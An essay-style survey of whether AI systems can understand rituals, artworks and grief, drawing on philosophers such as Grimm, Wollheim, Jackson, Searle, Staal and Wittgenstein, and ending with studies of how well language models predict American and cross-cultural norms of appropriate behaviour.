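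Someone could grasp all of this and still be baffled that anyone would want such things. Grimm thinks this person can't see the other person's aims as good, or at least as worth choosing, and that doing so takes "a different cognitive attitude". For example, an observer could know every clause of Suits's definition of a game and correctly predict that golfers will not carry the ball to the hole. But an observer who had never found anything fun would not understand why anyone would choose such an inefficient way to get a ball into a hole.

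Morales-Carbonell objects that seeing something as desirable may be another case of grasping how things depend on one another. We can judge that Sven is able to desire chocolate by knowing that he has eaten it before, by knowing that his sister Sara, who is like him, eats it, or by imagining him eating it. We can use the same methods to find out what we ourselves are able to desire. On this account, Grimm's idea holds only for a narrower kind of understanding, which people reach by actually coming to want what the other person wants.

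If Grimm's argument is right, understanding requires desire, but philosophers disagree about whether desire has to involve feeling. A chess program pursues checkmate, and some would call that a desire in a thin sense, though hardly anyone thinks the program enjoys winning. The argument therefore rules out understanding more clearly in a system with no aims of its own than in one that has aims but no feelings.

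### Judging a painting nobody has shown you

In art, the best-known version of this view is the "acquaintance principle", which Richard Wollheim named in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. According to the principle, judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and, except within very narrow limits, one person cannot pass them on to another.

Ordinary speech supports him. It sounds odd to say "It's a beautiful film, though I haven't seen it", but not to say that an unseen film is three hours long. The best explanation comes from another British philosopher, Frank Sibley, who argued that no list of a work's other features guarantees that it is graceful. Two vases may fit the same description, yet a slight difference in the curve of the neck may ruin one of them. A description therefore cannot give a listener the basis for the judgement, so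 he has to look for himself. A good critic helps by pointing to the curve until the listener sees it.

Some philosophers have similar doubts about whether understanding of any kind can be passed on. Linda Zagzebski argues that people can only grasp things first hand, and Alison Hills argues that understanding is an ability, which a speaker cannot simply give to a listener. Grimm disagrees. If someone arrives late and says "traffic", her friend understands why at once, because he already knows about traffic. To understand an explanation of a slow movement by Schubert, a listener may need to have already been moved by music.

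There are several awkward cases for Wollheim's principle:

- People call the lost paintings of the Greek artist Apelles great, on the word of ancient writers.
- Many people judge buildings and paintings from photographs. If a photograph is close enough to first-hand experience, a vision-language model is not obviously worse placed than they are.
- Marcel Duchamp exhibited a urinal as a sculpture in 1917, or tried to. One can judge whether this was a good idea without seeing the urinal, which has since disappeared.
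- A man whose friend has been right about fifty films has good grounds for believing her about the next one.

Defenders can answer that in most of these cases people adopt someone else's belief about a work's value, which is different from appreciating the work. This is reasonable, but it makes the principle a weaker objection to AI understanding. A system could then know that a painting is beautiful, and why people think so, and lack only the appreciation.

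The principle also requires experience rather than emotion, so a bored critic who has seen the painting still satisfies it. *The Rothko Test for AI*, a blog essay, goes further and requires an encounter that changes the viewer. Some people weep in front of Mark Rothko's large fields of colour, some feel oppressed and others feel nothing. A model can describe the composition and the reviews, but according to the essay the painting does not affect it. The essay makes the same argument about René Magritte's picture of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe", because the caption cannot surprise a system that never mistook the picture for a pipe. The essay admits that it has no clear criterion for a real encounter, and that many people's visits to galleries would fail the test too. People who feel nothing in front of a Rothko can also know what the paintings in the Rothko Chapel in Houston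 are for. Wollheim's principle is about judging a work's value, which is a different achievement from knowing what the work counts as for other people.

### What Mary learns

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson used a thought experiment to distinguish knowing all about an experience from knowing what it is like. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including everything that happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

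Someone who had read every study of grief but had never been attached to anyone would be in Mary's position. Stephen Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a more familiar example. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, the mother means that the girl has not yet had the experience that goes with the word and will probably misapply it until she does.

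Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied to Jackson that Mary gains new abilities but learns no new fact. She can now imagine, remember and recognise red. She is like someone who has read everything about bicycles and finally learns to ride one. Jackson later gave up his original conclusion and accepted a reply of this sort. One difficulty is that people looking at a very particular shade seem to know what it is like, even when they lack the ability to imagine it or pick it out an hour later.

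If Nemirow and Lewis are right, the useful question about an AI system is which of these abilities it has. Language models can recognise grief in a letter, but it is much less clear whether they can imagine grief rather than just describe it. Lewis also thought that experience is only the usual way to acquire such abilities, and that brain surgery could in principle give them to someone who had never seen red. So his reply does not require a system to have grieved in order to know what grief is like.

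Before Mary left the room, she knew a good deal about the social meaning of red. She could have explained that drivers stop at red lights and that Chinese brides traditionally wear red. Seeing the tomato adds nothing to this knowledge. Grief may be a harder case than colour, though. A society could use green for "stop" without much changing, because the choice is a convention. But a funeral would hardly be a funeral if people did not mind death, so someone who does not know what it is like to mind may be missing more than Mary was.

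### The condolence letter from the Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 was aimed at a claim about social understanding, although it is usually presented as an argument about language. Researchers had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether he ate it, although the answer isn't in the story. Answering correctly depends on knowing what people do in restaurants, and some of the researchers' supporters took such answers to show that the program understood the story.

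Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him stories and questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know, and the rule book tells him which shapes to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the stories. A computer running the rules as a program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He could also use such a rule book to write a condolence letter that made a widow cry, without knowing that anyone had died.

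But the man in the room can grieve as well as anyone, and if somebody translated the widow's letter, he would understand it immediately. Without a translation, he has no way to connect the shapes to the death. If the argument works, it shows that having the right symbols does not guarantee understanding what they mean. It gives no support to the idea that what is missing is an emotion.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply think this answer assumes what it is meant to prove. A rule book good enough to discuss any story would be unimaginably complex, and running it might create a second mind in the man's head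 that understood the stories without his noticing. No human being could run such a rule book, so it is hard to trust anyone's intuitions about what would happen.

Language models have made Searle's sharp distinction between form and meaning harder to defend. Durt and colleagues ask how a system trained only on form could recombine it into text with new and relevant meaning. They answer that word statistics already carry part of the meaning, but they still don't attribute understanding to the models.

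The systems reply also makes it easier to distinguish understanding from feeling. It is a little strange to say that the room as a whole knows what a condolence letter is for, but much stranger to say that the room feels sorry.

### Compassion, bodies and the Church

Several recent writers on AI hold that feeling, or the living body it depends on, is part of understanding. In *What AI Can't Know*, an essay in the Buddhist magazine *Lion's Roar* (December 2026), the psychologist M. J. Crockett argues that compassion cannot be programmed, and that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, cultivated "warm hand to warm hand". Crockett writes that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot", and recalls doing so with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Crockett was distracted that day, and worried for weeks afterwards about having squandered their last moments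 together. Crockett still sees why others find a Buddhist AI attractive, since it could quote any sutra at any hour and would have no fleshly temptations.

The story shows how much another person's presence can matter. It is weaker evidence about what an AI system could know, because readers who have never met Halifax understand the worry from a few sentences. Crockett could fairly reply that those readers understand it because they have people of their own to lose.

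The most developed statement of this view is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which treats human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, body included, and growing through a personal history. It criticises the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's, for ignoring how the machine produces its answers. It says that intelligence in its fullest sense includes the ability to "savor what is true, good, and beautiful", and that people learn from an illness, a sunset or an embrace after a quarrel in a way that no device working only with data can match. The document also denies that any AI application can "genuinely experience empathy", because emotions involve a person's whole relation to the world and to their own life. It adds that true empathy includes grasping the meaning behind another person's silences.

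Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026), signed on 15 May. Strain (2026) quotes the central passage in *AI's promise must not come at the cost of human dignity*. Leo writes that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and that, though they may simulate empathy, "they do not understand what they produce". He also denies that they grasp the ultimate meaning of situations.

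Some of the best examples for these arguments about the body come from rituals. *Bodies Remember What Minds Alone Cannot* (2026), a blog post, describes how Christians at the Eucharist stand, answer, break bread and taste it. They remember Jesus by doing these things together, not only by calling him to mind. But a robot could stand and break bread, so having a body that performs the right movements can't be what matters. The Vatican would answer that a robot has no life of its own for the rite to become part of, which is close to Haugeland's complaint that computers don't care about anything.

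A comparison in Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) explains why people who hold this view are not impressed by better models. A perfect copy of the baseball player Pete Rose's signature is not his signature, because he didn't write it. The comparison fits being a mourner or offering a condolence, which counts as a friend's only if it comes from that friend. It is a weaker fit for understanding them. Knowing what a condolence means seems more like knowing how to multiply, where anyone who reliably gets it right and can explain why has the skill, however they learned it.

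### Understanding without sharing the feeling

People often understand rites that repel them. A historian can explain why eighteenth-century Londoners took their children to public hangings and expected a speech from the condemned man, without sharing their excitement. If understanding required sharing the feeling, nobody could fully understand a lynch mob without wanting to join it. People also understand emotions they have not had. Someone who has never been jealous can follow *Othello*, and researchers have studied what blind people, dancers and fire-walkers know about experiences they do not share with other people.

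Defenders can say that it is enough for the historian to have been angry and excited about other things. Grimm could add that the historian needs to see only some good in the hanging, such as the return of order after a murder. These replies save the view by weakening it, so that understanding requires only a general stock of human feelings. Almost everyone has that, so we cannot tell from ordinary cases whether understanding depends on it.

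Brain injuries provide a rougher test. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who became emotionally flat after surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His intelligence was normal. In laboratory tests he could suggest ways of handling awkward social situations and foresee how each would turn out, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do. In his own life he made one disastrous decision after another. According to Tech Policy Press' *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*, Damasio's explanation is that the body attaches emotional weight to experiences before conscious reasoning begins.

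Elliot's case suggests that social knowledge can survive the loss of much feeling, though the ability to act on it may not. But he had learned what he knew while his emotions were normal. In 1999 Damasio and his colleagues reported on two adults with damage to similar parts of the brain, suffered before they were sixteen months old. Unlike Elliot, both reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. This fits the claim that people need feeling to acquire social knowledge. However, two patients are a very small sample, and the injuries may have affected more than emotion. The cases also show only how humans learn, whereas a language model learns from the writing of people whose emotions had already guided their sense of what mattered.

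A model may therefore be able to re-enact a mourner's thoughts without having her feelings. Suppose a widow leaves her husband's coat on its hook for a year. The model can reason that he wore it every day, that somebody would have to decide to take it down, and that for her the decision would mean accepting that he is not coming back. It can then predict that she would be upset if a helpful neighbour gave the coat to charity, and perhaps pleased if her son wore it. Each step follows from the last by the kind of thinking that Collingwood and Heal described, and none requires the model to feel grief.

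People who treat feeling as a means to understanding would expect a system without feelings to fail somewhere. Grief affects what people notice, so a system that doesn't feel it may miss a detail that matters to a widow, such as a shopping list in her late husband's coat pocket. This prediction is sensible but could turn out false. People who treat feeling as part of understanding would not change their minds even if the system identified such details every time. They would then agree with their opponents about what the system can do, but disagree about which abilities should be called "understanding".

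### Where consciousness matters

Some of this dispute depends on whether an AI system could be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. If no AI system is conscious, none can know what grief is like in the way a bereaved person does, have lived experience in Dilthey's sense, or be moved by a Rothko. The Vatican would also be right to deny that AI systems have empathy.

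Being conscious would not be enough, though. A system that had experiences of some kind but was attached to nobody would be hardly closer to grief than an unconscious one. Crockett and the Vatican would want to know what sort of life it had. Grimm's demand also concerns whether the system could want what people want.

Collingwood's re-enactment and Heal's thinking along require reasoning well about what people have in mind. A system needs no feeling to do this, explain a rite, judge a new case or notice a mistake, unless feeling turns out to be the only way to acquire those skills. The role of feeling is less clear in the debate over the Chinese room. Searle came to tie meaning closely to consciousness, while defenders of the systems reply can hold that the room understands and leave open whether it experiences anything.

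There is little agreement about how to tell whether a model feels. When the Vatican presented Leo's encyclical, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported that his team had found internal states in models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and said he did not know what this meant. A state that functionally mirrors grief affects a system's behavior in some of the ways grief affects people's. This could help the system detect what matters to a mourner, whether or not the state feels like anything. Strain thinks anyone who believes machines have emotions must prove it.

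Language models' statements about their own feelings are poor evidence of whether they have any. Durt and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic. It replied that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus, an answer that could easily have come from one of the survey's human participants. *In praise of empathic AI* describes an early version of ChatGPT that expressed sorrow at people's worries but also told them it could not share feelings as humans do. Both models had learned from text in which people describe their feelings, and developers had trained ChatGPT further on how to talk about itself.

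Understanding the silences that the Vatican mentions can mean working out their cause or sharing in them. A system that knew the family could work out, without feeling anything, that Ruth's aunt has gone quiet because someone brought up the dead man's debts. Whether it could also keep her company in that silence depends on whether it is conscious.

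## The view that rituals and artworks have no hidden meaning to find

Geertz, Winch and Dilthey disagree about how an outsider could learn what a rite means, but they all assume that it means something. Some people who studied particular rites closely came to doubt this. They asked participants what the rites meant, and got either no answer or a different answer from each person. If they are right, an AI system that can't say what a ritual stands for may not have failed, and one that explains it fluently may be making the explanation up.

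### Rules without meaning

In 1975 Frits Staal, a philosopher and Sanskrit scholar, filmed a performance of the Agnicayana, a fire ritual that dates from Vedic India. Over twelve days, Nambudiri brahmins in Kerala built an altar, lit a fire and made offerings to the fire god Agni, chanting throughout. Four years later Staal published an essay called "The Meaninglessness of Ritual".

In a passage that Jones (2017) reprints in *The meaninglessness of ritual*, Staal describes performers wholly absorbed in getting each act, recitation and chant right, and says that no symbolic meanings go through their minds. Brahmins explained that they perform the rituals because their ancestors did, because it is their duty, because it is good for society, or because it leads to immortality. The best ritualists most consistently answered, "we act according to the rules because this is our tradition". Staal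 compared them to the dancer Isadora Duncan, who said there would be no point in dancing something if she could tell people what it meant.

The rules are very detailed. Staal (1982), in *The Science of Ritual*, sets out those for the "firewood verses", which one priest recites while another feeds the fire:

- The reciter sits cross-legged to the west of the fire, facing east with his hands folded. The other priest stands to the north-west of the altar.
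- The simplest version has eleven verses. The priest recites the first and last three times each, which makes fifteen recitations.
- Each verse has three parts, and he breathes after the second part instead of at the end.
- He turns the end of the last syllable into a long "o" that runs on into the next verse. Only then may the other priest put a stick on the fire.

Staal thought such rules work like grammar. Priests repeat sequences and embed one sequence in another, so a few rules can generate very long rites. He concluded that ritual is "pure activity, without meaning or goal". He meant that the chants have no connection with the acts they accompany, and that neither refers to anything outside the ritual. He did not think the verses were gibberish, apart from syllables such as "om". As Snodgrass (1998) points out in *Language, Rules and Ritual*, Staal translated 420 pages of the verses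 into intelligible English.

If there are only rules, an observer who masters them has nothing more to understand. Watching would reveal some of them. Someone who filmed the simplest version might conclude either that the priest must make fifteen recitations or that he must say the first and last verses three times, however many verses there are. A longer version has thirteen verses and seventeen recitations, so a second film would favour the latter rule. If the priest faced east every time, it would be harder to tell from film whether he had to. But a manual or a teacher could settle that in a sentence, and nothing in Staal's account would prevent a machine from learning the rule.

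Snodgrass objects that Indian tradition is full of explanations of the rite. One major Sanskrit text, the *Satapatha Brahmana*, consists entirely of them. Staal answered that priests added these explanations later, to justify a practice whose lack of meaning had become obvious. Snodgrass complains that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because Staal can dismiss any meaning as a later addition. Snodgrass also describes the goma, a Japanese Buddhist descendant of the fire ritual that still uses Sanskrit chants. Its acts have precise meanings and aims, and its chants refer to the acts or to the beings they invoke.

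The goma is strong evidence against a claim about ritual in general, but it doesn't show that Staal was wrong about Kerala, since the Japanese version could have acquired its meanings on the way to Japan. In any case, someone who wants to understand a rite today has little reason to care whether its meaning is original. A wedding ring would still be a sign of marriage if people had first worn such rings for decoration. Staal's phrase "without goal" is also too strong for his own evidence, because a brahmin who performs a rite to become immortal has a goal.

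Participants' beliefs can also change the rules. Jones cites Poul Andersen, another scholar of Daoist ritual, who holds that participants' interpretations affect how performances develop over time. If so, an observer who knew only the current rules would struggle to say which of them people might give up. *Ritual Syntax Revisited* defends Staal's method for tracing how rites change when they pass from one culture to another. The method may well be good for that, but explaining why people wanted a change is harder than recording it.

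Snodgrass likened Staal to the AI researchers of his day, who hoped to make computers understand language by programming them with its rules. He objected that understanding depends on the whole situation in which people speak. His objection applies better to their approach than to today's language models, which learn from how people use words in context rather than from programmed rules.

### Symbols that are not a code

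The French anthropologist Dan Sperber had the same trouble as Staal when he studied sacrifices and divination in southern Ethiopia. People told him they did these things because their forefathers had. In Edge's *The Function of Reason*, he recalls searching in vain for a wise old man who would know more. Miner's narrator got equally vague answers about the medicine chest and supplied his own theory. Sperber instead had a dream in which he told himself to listen, because what people were saying might be exactly right. He was so agitated that he flew back to Paris and began the book that became *Rethinking Symbolism* (1975).

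A code pairs each signal with a message, as Morse code does. Sperber argued that ritual symbols would make a terrible code, because they take a great deal of effort and leave the message vague, when people could simply talk. In some societies experts do say what each symbol means, but their explanations are also mysterious and need interpreting. He concluded that symbols direct people's attention and bring things to mind. A coffin in the middle of a room makes everyone think about the dead man, but his widow may remember their wedding and his business partner an unpaid debt, and neither has decoded the coffin wrongly. According to the description of the Spanish edition of his book, *El Simbolismo en General* (Sperber, 1978), symbolism gives people a common orientation without ruling out individual interpretations.

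Sperber has a good case against treating a rite as a message in disguise, but some symbols do carry messages. People wear black armbands to let strangers know they are in mourning without having to tell each one. Sperber came to see communication as a continuum, from precise remarks such as "It is 6:15" to much vaguer effects. An AI system that assigned a fixed meaning to every object at a funeral would be right about the armband but would probably misdescribe the coffin.

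### One rite, many meanings

Freschi (2012), in *The inner power of rituals*, suggests amending Staal's slogan to "rules without a *fixed* meaning", since the meaning varies with the time and the performer. The anthropologists Caroline Humphrey and James Laidlaw found something like this among the Jains of Jaipur, India, where they went in 1985 to discover the symbolic meanings of the puja, the daily temple worship. Worshippers bathe and decorate statues of teachers who have escaped the cycle of rebirth and so cannot help them. In *Seen worshipping with intent* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Humphrey and Laidlaw's book, Padmanabh Jaini explains that this leaves no apparent reason for the rite, so Jains give many different reasons. No church enforces an official meaning, and the monks and nuns who know the doctrine do not perform the physical rites.

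Laidlaw and Humphrey (2006) explain in *Action* how people can give such different explanations and still be performing the same act. Outside ritual, what someone does normally depends on what he intends, as with a wink. First Things' *Ritual Theory*, which discusses their work, gives the example of Judas, whose kiss was a betrayal because he meant it to identify Jesus to the soldiers.

Suppose a Jain woman lifts an oil lamp towards a statue. She might be lighting the statue up, offering it the lamp, or representing the light of the teacher's doctrine. Outside the puja, her intention would decide which of these she was doing, but within it she is performing lamp worship whatever she has in mind. The shared rules determine what lifting the lamp counts as, much as the rules of tennis determine what counts as a serve.

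Jaini takes this to mean that one can identify a ritual act just by observing it, but this is true only if the observer already knows the rules. Laidlaw and Humphrey say that the woman's movements may not be intelligible at all to someone who merely watches, and that one should look instead to the public knowledge that existed before she arrived. A system trained on testimony can have that knowledge, while one trained only on silent film would have to reconstruct it. One of the woman's intentions still matters, because she must be there to perform the rite. If she were just playing along, she would be like Ryle's boy parodying a wink.

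Many religious teachers dislike empty ritual. Jain teachers urge worshippers to learn a meaning for each act and to mean it as they perform the act, which Laidlaw and Humphrey call "meaning to mean". Some worshippers use songs or meditation to feel these meanings. Others become absorbed in the physical acts and reach an emotional state without thinking of any symbolic meaning.

When interpretations vary this much, a good interpreter should be able to describe how they differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45 out of 100 worshippers say the lamp stands for knowledge, 25 call it an offering, and 30 have nothing in mind. A system that replies "the lamp symbolises knowledge" gives the most common answer but is wrong about most of the worshippers. A better system would report all three responses, predict that people who had studied with a monk would tend to say the lamp stands for knowledge,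 and recognise interpretations that none of the worshippers would accept.

Teachers and scholars write a lot about what the lamp means, but the thirty people with nothing in mind have little reason to write anything. A language model that learned from these texts would probably credit worshippers with more symbolism than they have in mind. To correct for this, researchers would need to ask a good cross-section of worshippers what the lamp means to them and record "I don't know" as an answer.

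Humphrey and Laidlaw admit that the puja, in which someone may simply sit and meditate, is an unusual rite. A wedding leaves much less room for variety, since the couple say aloud what they are doing. But guests who agree that two people got married may still disagree about what marriage is.

### Kissing a photograph

The British scholar James Frazer argued in *The Golden Bough* that magic is a kind of mistaken science. Wittgenstein started making scathing notes on the book in 1931, and *The Mythology in Our Language* (Wittgenstein, 2018) gives them in a new translation. People kiss a picture of someone they love, he wrote, without believing that this will affect the person in it. "We act in this way and then feel satisfied." He sometimes hit the ground with his cane when angry, though he did not think the ground was to blame. The man who stabs an image of his enemy still builds his hut out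 of real wood, so he can hardly be confused about how things work.

Frazer had also described an African "King of the Rain", to whom people brought cows at the end of March in return for rain. Wittgenstein pointed out that the rains come then anyway, and argued that if people thought the king could make rain, they would ask him in the dry months. This argument is not decisive, because Frazer's source says they credited the king with giving rain at the proper time, and someone might sincerely believe that. Wittgenstein's claim that all rites are like hitting the ground in anger is also too sweeping. Some people do expect a rite to work, and would stop performing it if they were convinced it didn't.

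If there is no theory behind the kiss, it isn't obvious how anyone understands it. Wittgenstein's answer supports the view that understanding requires feeling. He says that even Frazer's explanations work only because they appeal to "an inclination in ourselves". After Franz Schubert died, his brother cut some of his scores into pieces a few bars long and gave them to favourite pupils. Wittgenstein found this as understandable a gesture of piety as keeping the scores untouched, and he would have understood burning them too. These acts have almost nothing in common physically, but a reader can recognise the impulse that connects them. Michael Puett, a historian of China, likewise reads Wittgenstein's notes as exploring our own inclinations.

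Wittgenstein's account of the Beltane festival in Scotland also supports this view. In the eighteenth century, people there shared out a cake, seized whoever got a particular piece and pretended to put him in the fire. For a while afterwards they spoke of him as dead. Frazer suspected this was a relic of human sacrifice. Wittgenstein thought the custom would strike us as sinister even if Frazer had its history wrong, because we bring the sinister quality to it from our own inner experience.

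A being without such impulses would need some other way of telling which acts express them. Wittgenstein remarked that we could invent rites ourselves and that it would only be chance if nobody practised them. This suggests testing whether a system can tell that burning Schubert's scores at his grave could be an act of piety, while burning them to heat the house could not. A system that kept drawing such distinctions correctly in new cases would have learned what the impulse leads people to do, perhaps from what they have written about it. Wittgenstein explains well in his notes how humans draw these distinctions, but he gives no argument that theirs is the only way.

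### Who decides what a poem means

Unlike ancient rites, artworks usually have a known maker, who may have had something in mind. Intentionalists hold that the maker's intention fixes what the work means. One of them, a Professor Stoll, compared the critic to a judge working out what someone intended in a will. Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) attacked this view in *The Intentional Fallacy*. They argued that if the poet succeeded, the poem shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, the critic has to look outside the poem for an intention that never took effect in it. They thought a poem belongs to the public because its language does. They wrote mainly about judging whether a poem succeeds, but Wimsatt later said that they had also meant interpreting it. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, sees them as reacting against the Romantic emphasis on the poet's inner life.

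Their best example is a poem in which John Donne asks a woman to stay calm when he leaves. He writes that "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". One critic, who knew that Donne was interested in the new astronomy, thought this referred to the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley argue, without relying on what Donne had read, that he means an earthquake. The earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, but Donne writes about what the movement "did and meant", as if it were over. An earthquake also fits better with the floods of tears and tempests of sighs earlier in the poem.

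The speaker of T. S. Eliot's "Prufrock" hears mermaids singing, and a line of Donne's also mentions hearing them sing. Eliot was still alive when Wimsatt and Beardsley wrote about the poem, so a reader could have written to ask him whether he was alluding to Donne. They say that his reply would have nothing to do with the poem: "Critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle."

If intentionalists are right, a machine interpreter needs letters, drafts and ideally an author who will answer questions. When these are lost, neither the machine nor a human scholar may ever learn what the poem means. If Wimsatt and Beardsley are right, the machine needs grammar, dictionaries and a wide knowledge of literature, and language models have plenty of all three. They would still have to read words in the senses they had when the poem was written. Donne later mentions the "trepidation" of the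 spheres, for example, which is a term from the old astronomy and does not mean nervousness.

Unlike Staal, Wimsatt and Beardsley think there is a meaning to find, but they deny that it is hidden in the poet's head, which puts them close to Geertz. They seem right about Donne, since the public evidence is strong enough to outweigh a guess about what he had read. Eliot's mermaids are a harder case. Wimsatt and Beardsley admit that analysing the poem may not produce a certain answer, and they allow critics some evidence about what words meant privately to an author or his circle, so they have little reason to ignore a letter from Eliot. Such a letter could help to choose between two readings that the poem's words allow, though it could not justify a reading that they rule out.

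### Mattering without a message

A ritual can matter deeply to people who don't think it carries a message. If someone asked Ruth what her handful of earth stood for, she might only say that her family has always done it. But if the cemetery had banned it, she might have felt for years that she had not buried her brother properly. An observer who knew only the rules would notice the missing step without knowing that Ruth could bear to lose the readings or the flowers but not the earth.

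This is a good objection to the idea that someone who masters the rules lacks nothing. Staal's comparison with dance supports it, since people who cannot say what a dance means may still devote their lives to it. But the objection doesn't show that the ritual has a hidden message, because Ruth cares about doing the act. An observer could also learn how much the earth matters to her, since she would argue with the cemetery staff or come back later with a handful of earth in her coat pocket, and her cousins could have warned anyone who asked.

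Staal's argument also leaves social meaning largely intact, since the earth still counts as a farewell even if it symbolises nothing. A system that had learned only the official rules of burial could correctly tell Ruth that the funeral was valid without the earth, but be unable to explain why this didn't console her.

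## How well do AI systems predict what people find proper, moving or funny?

Ruth's cousins could have warned the cemetery staff because they knew what she would mind. Researchers have tested language models for this kind of knowledge by asking them to predict how people will judge an act, a story or a joke. The models do extremely well on everyday manners in the United States but much worse on how manners differ between countries. Their results on humour depend on whether they are asked to pick the funnier joke or explain a joke.

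### American manners

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues paired 37 behaviours, such as crying, belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 American adults (the same number by coincidence) each rated 50 of the scenarios online, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They asked five times and averaged the answers.

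GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89) and were off by an average of 0.68 points. Strimling and colleagues also measured how far each participant's own ratings were from the group averages, and found that GPT-4.5 came closer than any of the 555 participants. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also tried rounding the model's estimates, which were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the test with three newer models.

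| Model | Average miss, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

R² ranged from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.91 for GPT-5. GPT-5 explained more of the variation than GPT-4.5 but had larger errors. This can happen when a model puts the scenarios in nearly the right order but rates them too high, too low or too far apart.

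The scenarios include doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift, which etiquette books are unlikely to cover, so the models must have inferred most of their answers from writing about other things. This counts against the idea that a system has to live among people to learn their unwritten rules, at least when the rules are as widely shared as these.

### Mistakes that the models share

GPT-4.5 predicted an average appropriateness rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but the actual average was 6.43. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also underestimated it, while GPT-5 overestimated it. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated "reading" as a private activity that might disturb the service, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. All four models underestimated the rating for mumbling at the cinema. "Mumble" is usually a criticism, but in a cinema it is the considerate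 way to talk. All four overestimated the rating for kissing there, possibly because kissing is so common in films and novels.

Across the 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated. A little of this correlation comes from the survey itself, because if the people who rated a scenario were unusually strict, every model's estimate would look too generous. But the survey's average ratings were typically accurate to about a third of a point, so this can't explain most of the correlation.

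The models have read a great many descriptions of church services, so their mistake on the church question may come from how they interpret a three-word phrase. Someone who believes that only participants understand could argue instead that anyone who had sat through a service would get the question right. Asking the models what the person in church is probably reading would help to settle whether the phrase is the problem.

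### Guessing the average

GPT-4.5 beat every participant, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers asked it to predict the average rating and asked each person for their own. Suppose that five people rate kissing at the cinema 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2. The mean is 6, so their ratings miss it by 3, 2, 1, 2 and 4. A model that guesses 5 misses by only 1. It beats four of the five people and ties with the other, even if all five know that the average is about 6.

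Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison. They argue that when people rate how appropriate an act is, they mainly report what they take the shared standard to be, so their ratings are estimates too. That is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for kissing at the cinema, where people probably disagree about what the standard should be. The comparison counts all such disagreement as error.

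A later paper by the same team, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), compared the estimates of six models with those of 320 people on the same 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person. Human-model hybrids did better still, which suggests that people and models make somewhat different mistakes. The main result therefore holds up, and language models estimate the American consensus on manners better than most people do. However, a guest at a funeral also has to get on with particular relatives, whose views may be far from the average.

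### Ninety societies

The United States is probably the easiest country for AI models to predict, because Americans write so much of the text used to train them. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5 and three 2026 models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate each society's average for every scenario.

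GPT-5 now missed by 0.87 on a scale that spans five points, after missing by 0.81 on the American scale, which spans nine. All four models underestimated the differences between societies, with estimates that varied less than half as much across societies as the real averages did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey averages across societies, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern and about 0 would mean no relationship. The four models averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, and correcting for noise in the data raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

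The second failing is more serious because it partly explains the first. Someone who doesn't know whether Mongolians mind singing in a restaurant is best off guessing near the world average. GPT-5's guesses had a correlation of 0.27 with the true values, so to minimize squared error, their spread should have been only about 27% of the true spread. It was 49%, so the predicted differences between societies were still too large given how poorly GPT-5 predicted which societies were stricter.

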